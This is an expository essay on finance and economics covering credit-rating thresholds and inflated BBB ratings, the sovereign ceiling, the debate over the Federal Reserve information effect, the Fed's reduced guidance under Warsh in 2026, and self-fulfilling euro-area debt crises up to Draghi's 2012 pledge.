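A rule that makes investors avoid bonds below a certain rating may also make them overpay for risky bonds just above it. *Exorbitant Privilege?* (Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) examined American companies with BBB ratings whose accounts resembled those of companies in the next category down. Between 2009 and 2019, these companies paid less to borrow in the bond market than safer BBB companies did. The paper estimates the total benefit at between $47 billion and $129 billion.

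They attribute it to the Federal Reserve's purchases of government and mortgage bonds, which lowered the yields on safe assets. Insurers and some funds wanted higher yields without leaving investment grade, so they bought the riskiest bonds that qualified. Evidence beyond the companies' accounts also indicated that they were risky. They paid more than their peers for syndicated loans, which groups of banks arrange, and they were riskier by measures based on share prices. The discount existed only in the bond market and only in the BBB category.

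Many of the companies used the money to buy competitors. The consumer-goods company Newell Brands bought Jarden in 2016 and promised to reduce its debts afterwards. Its accounts implied a rating of B in 2015 and CCC+ by 2018, but S&P kept it at BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, until 2018. Newell lost its investment-grade rating in 2019. Over a few weeks in early 2020, agencies moved more than twice as much debt out of the BBB category as they had during the 2008 financial crisis.

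Agencies may hesitate to downgrade companies when the consequences would be severe. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's rating. According to Acharya and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies with such debt. The study treats this as a possible conflict of interest, since the companies pay for their ratings. In Manso's model, an honest agency might also be lenient, because a downgrade would create the risk it described. Newell's case fits the conflict-of-interest explanation better, because S&P held the rating steady for years and the company's finances still got worse.

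### Companies capped by their country's rating

Under their own "sovereign ceiling" rule, rating agencies rarely rate a company above the government of its home country. When an agency downgrades the government, it also tends to downgrade companies at the ceiling, even if their own finances have not changed. These downgrades provide a test of how ratings themselves affect companies.

Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, compared 73 companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated below it. They matched the companies by country, year, size, debts, foreign sales and dependence on government spending, among other things. The higher-rated companies were, if anything, better credit risks, so a recession should not have hurt them more.

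In the year of a government downgrade, the companies at the ceiling cut annual investment from 26.6% to 17.7% of their capital, while the comparison companies cut it by 2.6 percentage points. Bond yields also rose more for the companies at the ceiling, and there was weaker evidence that they borrowed less. The effects seemed stronger when the downgrade raised banks' capital requirements, as we would expect if rules were partly responsible. But Almeida and colleagues caution that 73 companies are too few to divide into smaller groups with confidence.

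The study is stronger causal evidence than most because the agency's policy, not the companies' prospects, determined which companies were downgraded. The size of the effect may not hold in ordinary times, because governments are usually downgraded during financial crises, when companies have few other ways to raise money.

### Attempts to reduce the reliance on ratings

After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to remove some of the thresholds. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published principles for taking ratings out of laws and regulations wherever possible. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required American federal agencies to do so and to find other measures of credit risk. The European Union adopted rules for rating agencies in 2009 and amended them in 2011 and 2013, partly to make investors less dependent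 on ratings.

Without ratings in their rules, American bank regulators now generally require the same capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one. This removes the jump in required capital between A− and BBB+, but also the reward for lending to the safer company. Section 939A does not cover state insurance rules, private contracts or the choices of index compilers. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) describes how insurance regulators separately replaced ratings of mortgage securities with outside estimates of expected losses.

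Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, used data on 33 countries from 1990 to 2023 to test whether such reforms had softened the effect of government downgrades. After a downgrade by Moody's, average growth over the following year was 1.11 percentage points lower, but the growth rate that a country had a one-in-twenty chance of falling below dropped by 2.95 points, for example from −1% to about −4%. The reforms partly reduced the effect of downgrades.

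It is hard to tell how much of this the downgrades caused, because agencies downgrade governments when they expect trouble, and the study's controls, such as share-price volatility and house prices, cannot account for everything an agency knows. To address this, Kladakis and Skouralis also predicted downgrades from the number of times large banks had mentioned sovereign ratings in earlier annual reports. But banks probably discuss ratings more when they are worried about the economy, so this does not fully separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the bad news.

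The evidence on reform is weaker still. Most of the national measures that Kladakis and Skouralis list govern how agencies register, handle conflicts of interest and disclose their methods, and none of these removes a threshold from a contract. Central banks also became more willing to support bond markets in the same years. An earlier study they cite found that the reforms had reduced the impact of some good news from the agencies but not of bad news.

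### The United States in May 2025

On Friday 16 May 2025, Moody's cut the United States from Aaa to Aa1, citing its growing debt and interest costs. S&P had removed the country's top rating in 2011, and Fitch had done so in 2023. The 2025 cut was only one notch smaller than Moody's and Fitch's cuts to AIG and applied to a much larger debt, but it crossed almost no important thresholds.

The international bank rules treat government debt rated from AAA to AA− alike and allow a capital requirement of zero. American rules require no capital against the credit risk of federal debt, whatever its rating. The United States was still nine notches above speculative grade. Even a fund that required a top rating might have been unaffected. If it used the middle of the three agencies' ratings, the United States had already ceased to qualify when Fitch acted in 2023. If it used the lowest, the United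 States had ceased to qualify in 2011. Moody's downgrade would have affected only funds that used the highest of the three ratings or Moody's alone. Moody's did apply its own ceiling, lowering the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by one notch the following Monday.

The yield on thirty-year government bonds rose above 5% that Monday, then fell back to close only a few hundredths of a percentage point higher than on Friday. Ten-year yields also finished slightly higher. Moves of this size are common on days without a downgrade. Moody's had warned of a possible cut in November 2023, and the country's debts were well known, so the downgrade contained little news. Yields rose further later in the week, but by then investors were also reacting to weak demand at an auction of twenty-year bonds and to a tax bill in Congress that would add to the debt. After S&P's cut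 in August 2011, yields had fallen because frightened investors sold shares and bought the bonds that S&P had just downgraded.

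## Federal Reserve announcements and the debate over the information effect

Moody's downgrade of the United States barely moved government bond yields, but a few words from a central bank can move them sharply. On 28 January 2004 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, left interest rates unchanged, as traders had expected, but changed a phrase in its statement. The five-year yield jumped by 0.25 percentage points within half an hour.

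The Fed sets short-term interest rates, so unlike a rating agency, it controls part of what it forecasts. It also employs a large staff of economists, so investors might treat its announcements as evidence about the economy as well as about its own plans. Economists have argued for more than 20 years about whether investors do this.

### What the Fed announces

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It has eight scheduled meetings a year and sometimes acts between them. Before 1994 it did not announce its decisions, so traders had to infer them from the Fed's dealings in the money market. Its first statement, on 4 February 1994, announced the first rate increase in five years. This surprised investors, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4% that day, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Warsh's gamble*.

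The Fed later added press conferences and quarterly projections of growth, unemployment and inflation. Since 2012 it has published the "dot plot", a chart on which each policymaker anonymously marks a path for the federal funds rate.

Few people outside banking borrow at the federal funds rate. Mortgages and business loans depend on longer-term rates, which reflect what investors expect the federal funds rate to be in the coming months and years. The Fed can therefore change the cost of a mortgage today by talking about what it will do next year, which economists call forward guidance.

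### Measuring a policy surprise

If investors expect a rate change, prices reflect it before the Fed acts. Researchers therefore study the policy surprise, the change in interest-rate futures in a short window around the announcement. The simplest of these futures pay out according to the average federal funds rate over a calendar month. Suppose the Fed announces a decision on the 20th day of a 30-day month, and the futures rate for that month rises by 0.05 percentage points. The new rate will apply for only 10 of the 30 days, so traders must have raised their estimate of it by three times as much, or 0.15 points.

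Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured the surprise in each announcement from 1990 to 2004, using a window from 10 minutes before the announcement to 20 minutes after it. A surprise can have the opposite sign to the decision. In June 2003 the Fed cut its rate from 1.25% to 1%, but many traders had expected a cut to 0.75%, so the announcement counts as a surprise tightening of 0.13 percentage points.

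The short window matters because the Fed often reacts to news from the same day. On 4 September 1992 the government published a very weak employment report at 8:30 a.m., and traders immediately bet on a rate cut. The Fed's cut became known at 11:30. The surprise was −0.22 points measured over the whole day but zero over the half hour, because traders already expected the cut.

With the half-hour window, a surprise increase of 0.25 points lowered the S&P 500 by about 1% on average. Surprises accounted for 36% of the variation in share prices within the window, compared with 12% when Gürkaynak and colleagues used daily changes.

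### Why words can move markets more than rate changes

On 28 January 2004, the Fed stopped saying that it could keep rates low "for a considerable period" and said instead that it could be patient about raising them. Traders concluded that increases would come sooner than they had thought, and the Fed did begin raising rates that June. The current rate was almost exactly what traders had expected, but two- and five-year yields moved more than around any other FOMC announcement in the 14 years of data.

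To allow for such cases, Gürkaynak and colleagues split each announcement into two parts. The target surprise is the unexpected change in the current rate. The path surprise is any change in the rates expected over the following year that the target surprise does not explain. They scaled the two so that surprises of equal size have the same effect on the interest rate expected a year ahead. The table shows their estimates for a surprise of 0.25 percentage points.

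| Asset | Target surprise | Path surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year yield | +0.12 points | +0.10 points |
| Five-year yield | +0.07 points | +0.09 points |
| Ten-year yield | +0.03 points | +0.07 points |
| S&P 500 | −1.07% | −0.24% |

The path surprise had more than twice the effect on ten-year yields that the target surprise had. It also accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in those yields that the two surprises together explained. Someone lending for ten years cares little about a quarter-point change that the Fed might soon undo, and more about a change in the expected path of rates.

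The path surprise includes anything that changed expectations, so it doesn't measure only the Fed's words. In December 1994, for instance, the Fed issued no statement, but its failure to raise rates made some traders expect larger increases later. However, 21 of the 25 largest path surprises came on days with a statement, and path surprises were usually small before statements began. The effect of the Fed's words also depends on its actions, because investors respond to a hint about next year's rates only if they expect the Fed to follow through.

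In the last row of the table, the path surprise had a much smaller effect on shares, even though it moved long-term interest rates more. The researchers could not distinguish this effect from zero. The result is odd because shares are claims on profits far into the future, so they should be sensitive to long-term rates. The researchers suggested that investors may also take a hint of higher rates as a sign that the economy is stronger than they had thought. Higher expected profits would then partly offset the damage to share prices from higher rates.

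### Promises and forecasts

Suppose a central bank says it will probably keep interest rates near zero for two years. It may be promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovers sooner, which should encourage companies to borrow and invest. Or it may be forecasting an economy so weak that it will have no reason to raise rates, which should make companies more cautious.

Jeffrey Campbell and co-authors (2012) called the promise Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not change his mind, and the forecast Delphic, after the Greek oracle. Mario Draghi's 2012 pledge to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro was a promise. The Fed's dot plot is a set of forecasts, which policymakers can revise at the next meeting. Many statements are ambiguous, and traders could have learned about the Fed's intentions, its view of the economy, or both from the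 change of phrase in January 2004.

### The puzzle in private forecasts

Every month the Blue Chip survey asks about 50 teams of professional forecasters for their predictions of growth, unemployment and inflation. Researchers can therefore test whether the forecasters change their minds when the Fed surprises them, using the equation

change in growth forecast = φ + θ × policy surprise + error

In standard models, an unexpected rise in interest rates discourages borrowing and slows the economy, so θ, the change in the growth forecast per point of surprise tightening, should be negative. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2018) found that it was positive. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, reproduced the estimate with 120 announcements from 1995 to 2014, excluding the worst of the financial crisis. They estimated θ at 0.92, with a standard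 error of 0.38, so a surprise tightening of 0.10 percentage points was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the growth forecast.

Nakamura and Steinsson attributed this to the information effect. When the Fed raises rates by more than expected, forecasters conclude that it has seen signs of economic strength that they missed. Christina and David Romer (2000) had already argued that the Fed forecast inflation better than private forecasters because it devoted far more resources to forecasting, and that its rate changes revealed some of what it knew. Campbell and co-authors found that forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts after a surprise tightening, whereas standard models predict that they would raise them.

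Jarociński and Karadi (2020), in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises*, used share prices to separate the two kinds of surprise. When the Fed simply tightens policy more than expected, interest rates rise and shares fall, but when it reveals good news about the economy, both rise. Tightening surprises preceded weaker growth, and good news preceded stronger growth. *Interest Rate Surprises*, a 2022 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, similarly found that tightening had larger effects on the economy after removing the information from the surprise.

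Share prices and interest rates can also rise together because investors have become less afraid of risk, whatever they think about growth. In *Nonmonetary News in Central Bank Communication*, Cieslak and Schrimpf therefore separated news about growth from changes in the reward investors demand for bearing risk. Together, these two outweighed news about policy in about 40% of the decisions announced by the Fed and the European Central Bank. News about growth played a relatively small part in announcements of the Fed's decisions, but a larger one in the minutes of its meetings and the chair's speeches.

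The evidence from private forecasts was also less consistent than it seemed. Nakamura and Steinsson found a significant effect on growth forecasts but not on unemployment or inflation forecasts. Campbell and co-authors found an effect on unemployment forecasts at some horizons but no significant effect on growth forecasts. A 2004 study found that the Romers' result for inflation came from the early 1980s, when the Fed under Paul Volcker brought inflation down sharply. Even in Nakamura and Steinsson's regression, policy surprises explained only 6% of the variation in growth forecasts.

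### Bauer and Swanson's alternative

The Blue Chip survey is monthly, and the average FOMC announcement comes on the 17th of the month. By then the government has usually published its employment report and new figures on prices and retail sales. Bauer and Swanson argue that strong figures lead forecasters to raise their growth forecasts and the Fed to raise interest rates by more than traders expect. Growth forecasts then rise along with surprise rate increases, even if nobody has learned anything about the economy from the Fed.

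This explanation requires traders to underestimate how strongly the Fed reacts to news. Suppose output is 2% above its normal level, and the Fed adds 0.5 percentage points to interest rates for each 1%, but traders think it adds only 0.4. They expect an increase of 0.8 points and get 1.0, a surprise of 0.2, even though they and the Fed have seen the same figures.

Bauer and Swanson found evidence that traders misjudged how the Fed responds to the economy. Economic news and market prices from before the Fed's announcements explained between 12 and 20% of the variation in the surprises. Traders who fully understood the Fed would already have used this information, so it should not have predicted the surprises. Changes in the reward for bearing risk could in principle produce the same pattern, but Bauer and Swanson cite estimates that these changes are too small. They think traders had trouble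 learning how the Fed behaves because it was becoming more responsive to the economy.

They then added the news to the forecast regression. Their controls included surprises in the figures for unemployment, jobs, growth and inflation, an index of business conditions, and recent changes in share prices, commodity prices and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. The table shows the estimates of θ for 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, with standard errors in brackets.

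| Private forecast | Without economic news | With economic news |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | +0.325 (0.302) | −0.588 (0.261) |
| Unemployment | −0.391 (0.194) | +0.328 (0.135) |
| Inflation | +0.288 (0.168) | −0.035 (0.160) |

With the controls, growth forecasts fall and unemployment forecasts rise after a surprise tightening, as standard models predict. The regressions also explain far more of the changes in forecasts, 42% instead of 1% for growth. The original puzzle was already weak in this longer sample, since the estimate of +0.325 is barely larger than its standard error. But the change of sign shows that the result depended heavily on leaving out news the forecasters had certainly seen.

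θ can be negative even if the Fed reveals some information. If a surprise tightening of 0.10 points lowers growth forecasts by 0.08 through higher borrowing costs and raises them by 0.02 because the Fed seems confident, the regression will show only the net fall of 0.06. Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that a small information effect could remain hidden in this way.

### Asking the forecasters

In July 2019, Bauer and Swanson asked the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip survey how they revised their forecasts after an FOMC announcement. Of the 36 who replied, 18 said they would lower their growth forecast after an unexpectedly high interest rate, 13 would leave it unchanged, and 5 said it depended on other factors. None said they would normally raise it. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's own economic projections, 24 said they did not revise their forecasts in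 response.

People who sell forecasts may not like to admit that they copy the Fed's. Bauer and Swanson promised them confidentiality, which removes the commercial reason to deny it, but some may still be too proud to admit it. Forecasters' daily behaviour is better evidence. One prize-winning firm, Macroeconomic Advisers, updated its estimate of growth in the current and next quarters almost every day. From 2002 onwards, it never changed the estimate in response to an FOMC announcement. However, these estimates cover at most about six months, and the Fed might have more to reveal about the following year.

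The Fed's forecasting record gives other forecasters little reason to defer to it. The table compares the typical errors, in percentage points, of the Fed's internal forecasts and the Blue Chip average from 1990 to 2013. The forecasts cover the current quarter and the next three combined.

| Variable | Fed | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Growth | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Inflation | 1.13 | 1.05 |

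The Fed forecast current-quarter inflation more accurately than private forecasters did, with a typical error of 0.89 points against their 1.15. Nakamura and Steinsson had pointed out that two equally accurate forecasters can still learn from each other if they know different things. Bauer and Swanson reply that the Fed reads the private forecasts, so any extra knowledge it has should have made its own forecasts better than those.

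### What share prices showed

Bauer and Swanson also looked at the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result. If the Fed had revealed good news on those days, a surprise tightening should have lowered share prices less than usual. The S&P 500 fell by an estimated 8.0% for each percentage point of surprise, compared with 7.1% for the other 110 announcements. The dollar's response was also similar in the two groups.

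One of the ten was the announcement of 28 January 2004. The S&P 500 fell 0.97% in the half hour around it, so traders evidently did not see the new phrase as good news on balance. The strengthening economy more easily explains the forecasters' higher growth forecasts that month.

Ten announcements are too few to rule out a moderate information effect. Both estimates have standard errors close to 2, so the true responses could differ by several percentage points in either direction. The test is stronger evidence against the idea that a large information effect on those ten days produced the original result.

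The dispute makes little difference to estimates of how much the Fed moves markets. In Bauer and Swanson's model, traders react to the whole surprise, whether it comes from a change of policy or from their own misreading of the Fed, so the half-hour event studies need no correction. The dispute matters more for estimates of how policy affects jobs and growth over the following months. Bauer and Swanson recommend removing the predictable part of the surprise before estimating these effects, and later found that doing so made the estimates substantially larger. Supporters of the information effect also think that raw surprises understate the power of policy, but for a different reason.

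### Replies since 2023

Jarociński and Karadi (2025) allowed for both explanations in a second paper, *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*. They used the joint movement of shares and interest rates to identify information from the Fed, and the predictability of surprises to identify traders' mistakes about how the Fed reacts to news. Both effects appeared in daily data. At the monthly level, which matters for growth and employment, the information effect remained and the mistakes had little impact.

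In *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises*, Ricco and Savini (2025) built a model in which people are unsure about both the economy and the Fed's policy rule, and derived tests to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. They concluded that misunderstandings of the rule had minimal effects and that the information effect explained the puzzles better.

These results weaken the claim that public news can explain everything. But the original regression is still unreliable, because the employment report comes out between the two surveys. The joint movement of shares and interest rates can also mislead, since Cieslak and Schrimpf found that changing attitudes to risk account for some of it.

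Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, argue that the Fed's projections, which it publishes at only half of its meetings, make policy surprises larger by giving investors information that the rate decision alone does not. This need not conflict with the responses of the 24 forecasters who said they ignored the projections. The Fed publishes its dots at the same time as its economic forecasts, and a trader can learn about future interest rates from the dots without believing that the Fed knows more about growth.

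### When a public forecast gets too much weight

A Fed forecast could have too much influence on prices even if investors know exactly how accurate it is. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed how in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone has a private estimate of some quantity and sees the same public forecast. Each person wants to be close to both the truth and what other people do, like a trader who plans to sell to other traders next week. The public forecast helps with both, because it contains information about the truth and everyone else has seen it.

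Let α be the accuracy of the public forecast and β the accuracy of each private estimate, where accuracy means one divided by the average squared error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching other people. Then

weight on the public forecast = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

If the public forecast and people's private estimates are equally accurate, people who care only about the truth (r = 0) give the public forecast a weight of 50%. If r, the weight they place on matching each other, is 0.75, they give it 80%. Suppose the truth is 100, the private estimates average 100 and the public forecast is 104. People's actions will average 102 if r is 0 and 103.2 if r is 0.75. Nobody has made a mistake in the second case, because each person is right to expect the others to follow the public forecast.

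Morris and Shin showed that this can make publishing a forecast worse than publishing none. Suppose the public forecast's average squared error is ten times that of a private estimate, and r is again 0.75. People would minimize their error by giving the forecast a weight of about 9%, but they give it 29%, which makes their average squared error a third higher than if nobody had published it. The model assumes that matching other people brings no benefit to society as a whole.

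Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that, in this model, making the public forecast slightly more accurate can do harm only if its average squared error is more than eight times that of the private estimates. Publishing a forecast that is at least as accurate as a private estimate is always better than silence. In the example with equal accuracy, people give the public forecast too much weight, but publishing it still reduces their average squared error by about a third.

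The Fed's forecasts are nowhere near Svensson's limit. An average squared error eight times as large means a typical error nearly three times as large, and the Fed's errors for growth were only about 2% larger than those of the Blue Chip average. That average is also likely better than most investors' own estimates. But the model assumes that public and private errors are unrelated. The Fed and private forecasters study the same figures and often make the same mistakes, so the Fed's forecast adds less information than its accuracy suggests.

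### The Fed says less in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in 2026, thinks markets rely too much on its guidance. At his first meeting as chair, on 17 June, the Fed cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 and left out any hint about future rates. Warsh also declined to submit projections, so the dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*.

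The S&P 500 fell 1.2% that day. The ten-year yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% but fell back on Thursday, while the two-year yield was still 0.11 percentage points higher than before the meeting. These moves are poor evidence about the effect of saying less, because the Fed also published the other policymakers' projections. Nine of the 18 expected to raise rates before the end of the year, and six of those expected more than one increase. Since two-year yields closely follow expectations of what the Fed will do, the projections could explain much of the rise in the two-year yield.

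The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September. Investors had expected the increase, and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute the shift in their expectations partly to inflation figures and partly to the committee's own communications. Investors could evidently still anticipate a decision without formal guidance in the statement. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, had told Rugaber in June that speeches by the other 18 policymakers would get more attention if the chair said less.

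The Federal Reserve (2026) still published economic projections in September, but it may not keep them in their present form for long. Warsh has appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot and press conferences. He expected it and four other task forces to report initial findings in the autumn and mostly finish by the end of the year, according to Derby (2026) in *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*. In October he announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would have no rate vote and probably no policy statement, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. He wanted more time to discuss long-term strategy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

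Warsh objects to forward guidance partly because it can commit policymakers to a path that no longer suits the economy. The commentator Tim Mahedy agrees, writing in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026) that policymakers were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts". If they raise rates in December because they said in September that they would, their forecast will have been self-fulfilling.

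Warsh also wants to learn from market prices, which he called "probably the most important source of information" for central bankers. Prices are less useful for this if traders set them by copying the Fed's forecasts, because the Fed may then mistake its own opinion for independent support.

Giving less guidance has drawbacks too. Pearkes thinks guidance has lowered borrowing costs by reducing market swings, and that mortgage rates might be about a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. The economist David Andolfatto, formerly of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, supports dropping forward guidance but wants the Fed to explain in advance how it would respond to events such as a war or persistent inflation. If Bauer and Swanson are right that traders misjudge how strongly the Fed reacts to news, such explanations should make surprises smaller, even if the Fed publishes no interest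 rate forecast.

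## Self-fulfilling debt crises: the euro area from 2010 to 2012

The Federal Reserve can make its interest rate forecasts come true because it sets the rate. Investors in government bonds can collectively cause a default that they fear. If enough of them doubt that a government will repay, they demand more interest, and the extra interest may push the government into default. Between 2010 and 2012, bond yields in several euro-area countries rose much faster than their debts. Economists still disagree about how much of this rise was due to panic and how much to investors belatedly noticing that the countries were in trouble.

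### How fear of default can cause one

Calvo (1988) showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* that government debt, like Merton's bank, can have multiple equilibria, meaning outcomes that each come true if everyone expects them.

Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year. There is a 90% chance that it will be able to repay up to 120 at the end of the year, and a 10% chance that the economy will do badly and it will be able to repay only 105. If it owes more than it can pay, it defaults and lenders recover nothing. Lenders do not mind risk as long as they earn 3% on average.

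If lenders expect the government to repay whatever happens, they charge 3%. It then owes 103, which it can pay even in a bad year, so they are right. If they expect it to default in a bad year, they need a higher rate to make up for the loss:

0.9 × (1 + interest rate) = 1.03

The solution is 14.4%. At that rate the government owes 114.4, more than the 105 it would have in a bad year. It therefore defaults one time in ten, so the pessimistic lenders are also right.

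Lenders earn 3% on average in both cases, so they gain nothing from their pessimism. But a small lender cannot bring the rate down alone, because a government that owes everyone else 14.4% interest will still default in a bad year. A lender large enough to supply the whole 100 could charge 4% and be certain of getting 104 back. Calvo suggested a ceiling on interest rates as a possible remedy. In this example a ceiling of 5% would work, because the government can always repay 105.

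The size of the debt determines whether expectations matter.

| Amount borrowed | Interest rate that lenders' expectations can justify |
|---|---|
| Up to 91.7 | 3% |
| 91.8 to 101.9 | 3% or 14.4% |
| 102 to 104.8 | 14.4% |
| 105 or more | None, so nobody lends |

Now suppose the government is about to borrow its 100 at 3% when a respected forecaster warns of a 2% chance of default. The warning is baseless, but lenders believe it and ask for 5.1%. The government would then owe 105.1, slightly more than it could pay in a bad year. The real chance of default is now 10%, so the forecast of 2% was too low, and lenders who work this out will charge 14.4%. If lenders had believed it, a forecast of either zero or 10% would have been correct.

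A warning of a 1% chance of default would have had no lasting effect. Lenders would have asked for 4% interest, but the government could still have paid in full, so competition would have brought the rate back to 3%. Even a warning of a 2% chance would have had no lasting effect if the government had been borrowing only 90.

### Failed auctions and slow crises

Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe (2000) described a different kind of crisis, in which lenders refuse to lend at all. Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones rather than from taxes, which is called rolling over the debt. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, explain that lenders have no reason to buy new bonds if they expect the government to default straight afterwards. Without their money, the government may find repaying the old bonds too painful and default, as they expected. Calvo's model locates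 the danger in high interest rates, but in Cole and Kehoe's, offering a higher rate does not help because nobody wants a bond that will be worthless within days.

Such a crisis requires a weak economy and a lot of debt that falls due soon. In Bocola and Dovis's model, which they fitted to Italian data, a government with average income is vulnerable once its debt reaches 63% of annual output if the average maturity is five years, but only above 100% if it is eight years. Fear of a failed auction can also do damage without a default. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited* (Aguiar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that a government may respond by sharply cutting its borrowing, which forces it into austerity, or by selling even more bonds at low prices.

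Lorenzoni and Werning's *Slow Moving Debt Crises* (2019) studies a version of Calvo's problem that unfolds over years. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's output, and a seventh of it falls due each year. If investors' fear of default raises the interest rate on new bonds from 3% to 7%, the extra cost is only about 0.6% of output in the first year, but it grows as the government replaces more old bonds. If the government borrows to cover the cost, its debt grows faster, until the fear is justified. Low debt, long maturities and a government that responds quickly by raising taxes or cutting spending can all prevent this.

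A false warning that stops a government debt auction could be proved right within days. In a slow crisis, a false warning might not be proved right for years, and by then the government's accounts alone would look bad enough to justify it.

### The crisis in the euro area

Before 2008 Italy paid almost the same interest rate as Germany. The difference between their yields, which traders call the spread, rose to between 1 and 2 percentage points after the financial crisis and exceeded 4 points in 2011. By then Italy was entering its second recession in three years, and its debt relative to output had risen by 20 percentage points since 2008. Greece, Ireland and Portugal effectively lost access to the bond market in 2010 and 2011, and rating agencies repeatedly downgraded all three. Investors feared that the same would happen to Spain and Italy.

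De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, point out that the crisis struck the euro area even though government debt had grown faster in the United States and Britain. By the end of 2011, American debt was also larger relative to the economy than the euro area's. They argue that the euro area was more vulnerable because its member governments did not control their currency. The American and British governments borrow in money that their own central banks can create, so they can always pay their bondholders, though doing so may cause inflation. Spain borrowed in euros, and in 2011 nobody knew whether the European Central Bank would provide them in an emergency.

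De Grauwe and Ji add a model in which a government's decision to default depends on how much revenue it loses in a recession. Whatever investors expect, the government repays if the loss is small and defaults if it is very large. If the loss is between these extremes, the government defaults only if investors expect it to. They suggest that Germany was in the group that would repay, Greece was in the group that would default, and Ireland, Portugal and Spain were in the group where expectations decided the outcome.

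### "Whatever it takes"

On 26 July 2012, Mario Draghi, the president of the ECB, told an investment conference in London that the ECB would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough" (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). He also said that the extra interest some governments paid increasingly reflected the risk of "convertibility", the fear that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency. He considered this extra interest to be within the ECB's mandate where it stopped the ECB's own rates from reaching borrowers.

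Spain's ten-year yield, which had recently reached a record 7.6%, dropped to 7%, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). The euro and European shares also rose. Draghi's speech contained no new figures about Spain and no details of what the ECB would do, so yields must have fallen in response to the promise.

The ECB published the details on 6 September. Its *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) describes a programme, usually known as OMT, for buying government bonds from investors, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run. A country could qualify only by accepting the conditions of a European rescue programme. The ECB set no limit on the amount and agreed to rank equally with other bondholders in a default. If it had ranked ahead of them, each purchase would have left private investors with a smaller share of whatever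 a bankrupt government could still pay.

Draghi justified the plan in terms from economic theory. At that day's press conference, recorded in Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2012), he said that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium", with "self-fulfilling expectations that feed upon themselves". The central bank could break these expectations. But he also blamed the bad equilibrium on the countries' own policy mistakes, so he wanted the plan to carry conditions.

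The ECB had already bought government bonds in 2010 and 2011, and a reporter asked why a third attempt should work. In his answer, Draghi mainly stressed the conditions attached to the purchases. The lack of a limit on purchases probably mattered too, because investors who expect a buyer to run out of money have a reason to sell before it does.

The announcements alone lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about 2 percentage points, according to an ECB working paper that Bocola and Dovis cite. Seven years later, the ECB had not bought any bonds under the programme.

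The worked example shows how an unused promise can have such an effect. Suppose the central bank promises to lend the government its 100 at 5% whenever private lenders ask for a higher rate. Private lenders then know that the government will never owe more than 105 and can always repay, so they compete to lend at 3%, and the central bank does not have to lend. But if the government needs to borrow 103, the same promise is a subsidy. At 5% the government would owe about 108 and default in a bad year, so the central bank would get back only 94.5 on average for each 100 it lent. In both cases, yields would fall after the announcement and stay low for as long as investors believed the promise. The fact that yields did not rise again therefore cannot show whether the ECB ended a panic or offered a bailout.

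### How much of the spread was panic?

De Grauwe and Ji compared ten-year spreads over Germany in ten euro-area countries from 2000 to the autumn of 2011. They first estimated how much of each spread was explained by debt, growth, the price-adjusted exchange rate, and the country's accumulated deficits with the rest of the world. They then added an effect for each quarter, common to all the countries in a group, to capture movements that these fundamentals did not explain. Their control group was 14 developed countries with their own currencies.

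By the third quarter of 2011, the unexplained effect had reached 5.1 percentage points in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. It was about 1 point in the six countries the paper classed as "core", including Italy, and roughly zero in the control group. The paper concluded that market sentiment accounted for most of the rise in Spain's spread since 2008, about half in Ireland's and Portugal's, and less than 40% in Greece's.

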